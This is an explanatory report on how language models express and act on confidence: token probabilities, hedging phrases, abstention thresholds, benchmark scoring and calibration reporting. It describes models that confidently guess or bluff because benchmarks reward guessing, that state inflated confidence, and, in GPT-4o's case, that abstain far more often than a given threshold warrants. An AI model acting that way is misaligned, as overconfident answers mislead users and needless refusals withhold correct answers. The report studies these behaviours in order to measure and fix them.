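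The researchers would ask about each claim as "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?", once with "yes" listed first and once with "no" listed first. They would then repeat the questions with neutral letters in place of "yes" and "no". For every answer, they would record its token probability in the prompt that produced it, the stated confidence, and the share of 20 repeated answers that agree. They would put the same questions to a decision model. The test should also include Li and colleagues' controls. Li and colleagues asked Jev each question twice to measure random variation, and they compared the systems on pairs where both systems gave similar probabilities, because numbers close to 0 or 1 leave little room for a pair's sum to be far from 1.

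Each source would then get the same kind of correction, a multiplier and a shift fitted to the same few hundred labelled questions. Otherwise, a source could score best only because its raw numbers needed the smallest shift. The remaining questions would be used to calculate the Brier score and AUROC, separately for "yes" and "no" answers and for each wording. Kim and Kang's experience suggests that about 1,000 questions per model are enough to detect differences of the size they found.

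If one source had the best Brier score under every wording and for most models, it could fairly be called the best. If the best source changed with the wording even after correction, developers would have to test the sources on their own questions and choose one for each model and prompt.

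## Choosing between a probability, a phrase and no answer

Suppose a program has a confidence of 0.8 in "yes". It can show the user "yes, 80%", write "yes, I'm fairly certain", or withhold the answer because 0.8 is too low.

A probability lets users decide whether an answer is reliable enough for their purpose. Someone sorting old emails can act on an answer with a probability of 0.8, while a pharmacist checking a drug interaction will look up the interaction instead. Anyone who keeps a record of the probabilities can also compare them with the outcomes and correct them with a formula.

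Phrases are closer to how people mostly talk. Kalai and colleagues note that exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th". A phrase also avoids false precision. If the 0.8 comes from 16 matching answers out of 20, the long-run share could be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.92.

Abstention, or declining to answer, makes most sense when software will act on the answer without a person reading it, or when a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer. But abstention can also withhold many right answers. A program that withholds every answer with a calibrated confidence of 0.8 withholds four right answers for each wrong one.

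### How often "fairly certain" is right

Finding out how reliable a phrase such as "fairly certain" is requires counting how often the answers containing it are right. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) calculated this share for each phrase, using seven models from 2024 and seven datasets, two of which (BoolQ and StrategyQA) consist of yes-or-no questions. In their illustration, GPT-4o wrote "fairly certain" in 31 answers to StrategyQA questions, such as whether a banana can get a virus, and 20 of them (65%) were right. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 79%, so 31 answers are too few to rule out the 50% accuracy expected from a coin toss.

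They then checked whether a phrase's share on one set of questions predicts its share on another. The ECE rows below use the shares as confidences. The last row compares the order of the phrases, from least to most reliable, between datasets. A value of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means there is no relation.

| Measure | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, shares from the same dataset | 0.08 | 0.09 |
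| ECE, shares from other datasets | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| ECE, stated number | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Correlation of phrase order | 0.21 | 0.28 |

On familiar questions, phrases did better than stated numbers for every model except GPT-4o. But the comparison favours the phrases, because their probabilities came from labelled questions, while the stated numbers were uncorrected. On unfamiliar questions, the phrases lost their advantage. When a phrase was right 70% of the time on average, its accuracy typically varied by about 16 percentage points from one dataset to another.

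Much of this variation follows the difficulty of the questions, as it does for stated numbers. The low correlation of phrase order is a more serious problem, because "quite certainly" may be more reliable than "probably" on one dataset and less reliable on the next. The average correlation was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues kept only phrases with at least 100 uses. The main analysis had included phrases with as few as ten, and counts that small could produce a low correlation by chance. Stronger models were more consistent, so current models may well do better.

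Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for rarely using phrases that go with very low accuracy. This criticism doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, because if answers marked "doubtful" were right 10% of the time, the model should have given the opposite answer.

A developer can avoid the instability by having the program calculate a calibrated probability and look up the phrase in a fixed table, rather than letting the model choose the phrase. For example, "fairly certain" could always mean 0.75 to 0.90. The phrase is then as reliable as the number behind it but carries less information, so a user who needs a probability of at least 0.85 can't tell whether "fairly certain" is enough.

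### What readers make of it

Liu and colleagues cite evidence that people don't all interpret the same phrase the same way, so even a phrase with a fixed meaning can mislead. If one reader takes "fairly certain" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, they may act differently on the same answer, and at least one of them will misjudge the risk.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues, write that users adjust their trust to how confident a model appears. Citing two 2024 studies, they add that people are likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. If a model hedges every reply, users can't tell from its hedging which answers are doubtful.

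These findings concern how confident an answer sounds, not whether people understand "80%" better than "fairly certain". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also mention an argument by Ulmer and colleagues that accurate numbers can mislead if they are worded in a way people don't normally use. Printing the phrase and the number together is an easy precaution, since all readers can then at least see what the phrase stands for.

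### When an answer is worth the risk

Abstention needs a threshold, and the threshold depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a right answer earn 1 point, no answer 0, and a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. An answer with a probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so the program should answer when its confidence is above t and otherwise abstain. The table shows the expected score for a confidence of 0.8.

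| Threshold t | Loss for a wrong answer | Expected score at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.99 | 99 | −19 |

The rule works only with calibrated numbers. If a model reports 0.95 for answers that are right 80% of the time, a program with a threshold of 0.9 will give all of those answers and lose an average of one point on each.

On a yes-or-no question, a confidence threshold below 0.5 never leads a model to abstain, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 0.5. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer sets the threshold at 0.5, so it gives a model no reason to abstain from a yes-or-no question, though it would discourage guessing a person's birthday.

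Wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers can also carry different penalties. Suppose a program loses 99 points for missing a drug interaction and 1 point for a false alarm. It should say "no" only if it is at least 99% sure, but it can say "yes" whenever "yes" is more likely than "no". It abstains when the probability of "yes" is between 0.01 and 0.5. With penalties like these, a program needs the probability of "yes" and can't use a single confidence threshold for both answers.

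A number covers every threshold at once. To see this, use an equivalent version of the score in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining t. If a model states a confidence q and the program answers whenever q is above t, the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

qz + (1 − q²)/2 = ½ × (1 + z − (q − z)²),

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Apart from the constants, this is Damani and colleagues' training reward, z − (q − z)². Rewarding a model for an accurate number is therefore the same as rewarding it for abstaining correctly when the threshold could be anything.

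### Tests that reward guessing

Most benchmarks use t = 0, which gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same score of zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a major reason why models still guess when they are unsure. Guessing can't score worse than abstaining, however unlikely the guess is to be right, so developers who choose models by these scores will end up with models that guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

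The incentive to guess is strongest for yes-or-no questions, where a blind guess earns half a point on average, compared with 1/365 of a point for guessing a birthday. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a similar distinction for four other benchmarks. Guessing beats abstaining on multiple-choice tests even when the model knows nothing, but on open-ended tests it does so only when the model has at least some information.

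*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so it would rank first on a leaderboard.

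Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, as some human exams do. A model can then guess when wrong answers aren't penalized and hold back when they are. The researchers tried this with four leading models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent.

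| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With safeguard | Score, penalty of 1 stated | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy but raised it when there was a stated penalty for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues report that it also helped slightly when the question stated that mistakes carried no penalty, but in that case the safeguard only picked the better of two answers and never abstained, so it was a different method.

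The models answered too often even when told the penalty. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by always saying "I don't know". Their scores imply that, when they did answer, they were right less than 75% of the time at a penalty of 3 and less than 90% of the time at a penalty of 9.

More responses have added to the argument than objected to it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose keeping the current scoring and adding a calibration column to every leaderboard, which they consider compatible with Kalai and colleagues' proposal. Their version has the advantage of testing the whole range of confidence instead of one threshold. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use.

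It is harder to tell how much of the bluffing comes from benchmarks. The argument describes what a model that maximises its score would do, not how far such scores shaped real models. Training experiments give some support to the idea that scoring affects bluffing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. For yes-or-no questions, the reward would have to be more than half a point, because a random guess already earns half a point on average.

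### Whether a model can apply a threshold itself

A developer could leave the decision to the model by telling it to answer only when it is sure. This works only if the model's confidence influences whether it answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this with SimpleQA questions converted to a four-option format.

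GPT-4o first answered 1,000 questions without the option to abstain and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded its token probabilities and corrected them with temperature scaling. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. The corrected confidence from the first round predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

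To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers changed the internal state of Gemma 3 27B while it read 500 new questions. They based the change on the average difference between its internal states on 25 questions where it had strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and 25 where that preference was weak. The model abstained 28.2% of the time without intervention, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with an equally strong push toward high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers.

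The experiment shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that this something is confidence. The researchers chose the two groups partly by how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the difference between them may include a plain tendency to pick the fifth option. Their other results support calling it confidence. They measured token probability and stated confidence in the first round, before abstaining was possible. In all four models they analysed, both measures predicted abstention, and each added information the other lacked.

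A model can use its confidence to decide which questions to answer and still choose poorly. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the questions and was right on only 69.1% of the rest. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions from the same source. If that held here, a program that kept the same number of answers, choosing those with the highest probabilities, would have been right on at least 80% of them.

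The model also applied stated thresholds poorly. Kumaran and colleagues told it to abstain below a given confidence and varied the figure from 0 to 100%. Their fitted formula for the threshold at which GPT-4o abstained half the time, for questions of average difficulty, comes to roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when the stated threshold was only 46%, so it was much too cautious. Gemma had the opposite problem with the same prompt and abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 rewordings, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%.

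None of these questions were yes-or-no. But GPT-4o declined to answer too often here, and the four newer models in Kalai and colleagues' test answered too often, so the instruction can't be adjusted in the same direction for every model. It is safer for a program, rather than the model, to compare a calibrated number with the threshold and decide whether to give the answer.

### What the laboratories ask for

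OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values, as its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

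OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully meet the updated Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), citing Reuters. Anthropic, a competitor, also guides its models with written principles, which it calls a constitution.

A general duty to be truthful about uncertainty doesn't determine when a model should abstain. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, point out that the company has specified only that a right answer is better than none and that no answer is better than a wrong one. Any confidence threshold above 0 and below 1 fits that ranking. A model with a threshold of 0.4 would answer every yes-or-no question and one with a threshold of 0.99 would answer only when it was at least 99% confident, yet both would comply. The developer of each application still has to choose the threshold.

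### What a usable report contains

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want reviewers to treat a missing calibration score as a flaw in the method, and researchers to say which kind of confidence they tested. A single score is not enough information about a program that answers yes-or-no questions. Here is what a fuller report could look like for a made-up program that checks contracts for non-compete clauses.

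| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the number | Two-way token probability of "yes", corrected with Platt scaling on 300 other contracts |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, date of the test and full text of the prompt |
| Test questions | Contracts from the company's own files, 30% of which contain the clause |
| Number of questions | 1,200, none of them used for the correction |
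| Share answered | 70%, at a threshold of 0.90 |

The calibration curve should cover all 1,200 questions, including those on which the program abstained, and give an interval for each group.

| Average confidence | Questions | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 120 | 59% | 50% to 68% |
| 0.82 | 240 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| 0.96 | 840 | 96% | 94% to 97% |

This shows that the program is right on 96% of the questions it answers and would be right on 89% if it answered them all. The 96% would mean little without the share answered, because almost any program can score high by answering only the easiest questions. The intervals show that the test can't confidently distinguish the 0.61 group from coin tosses, and that it supports a claim of 94% accuracy for answers above the threshold but not 99%.

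The report should also include the same curve for the probability of "yes", because the combined figures can hide a bias toward "no". A lawyer who relies on the program's "no" would want to know about that bias.
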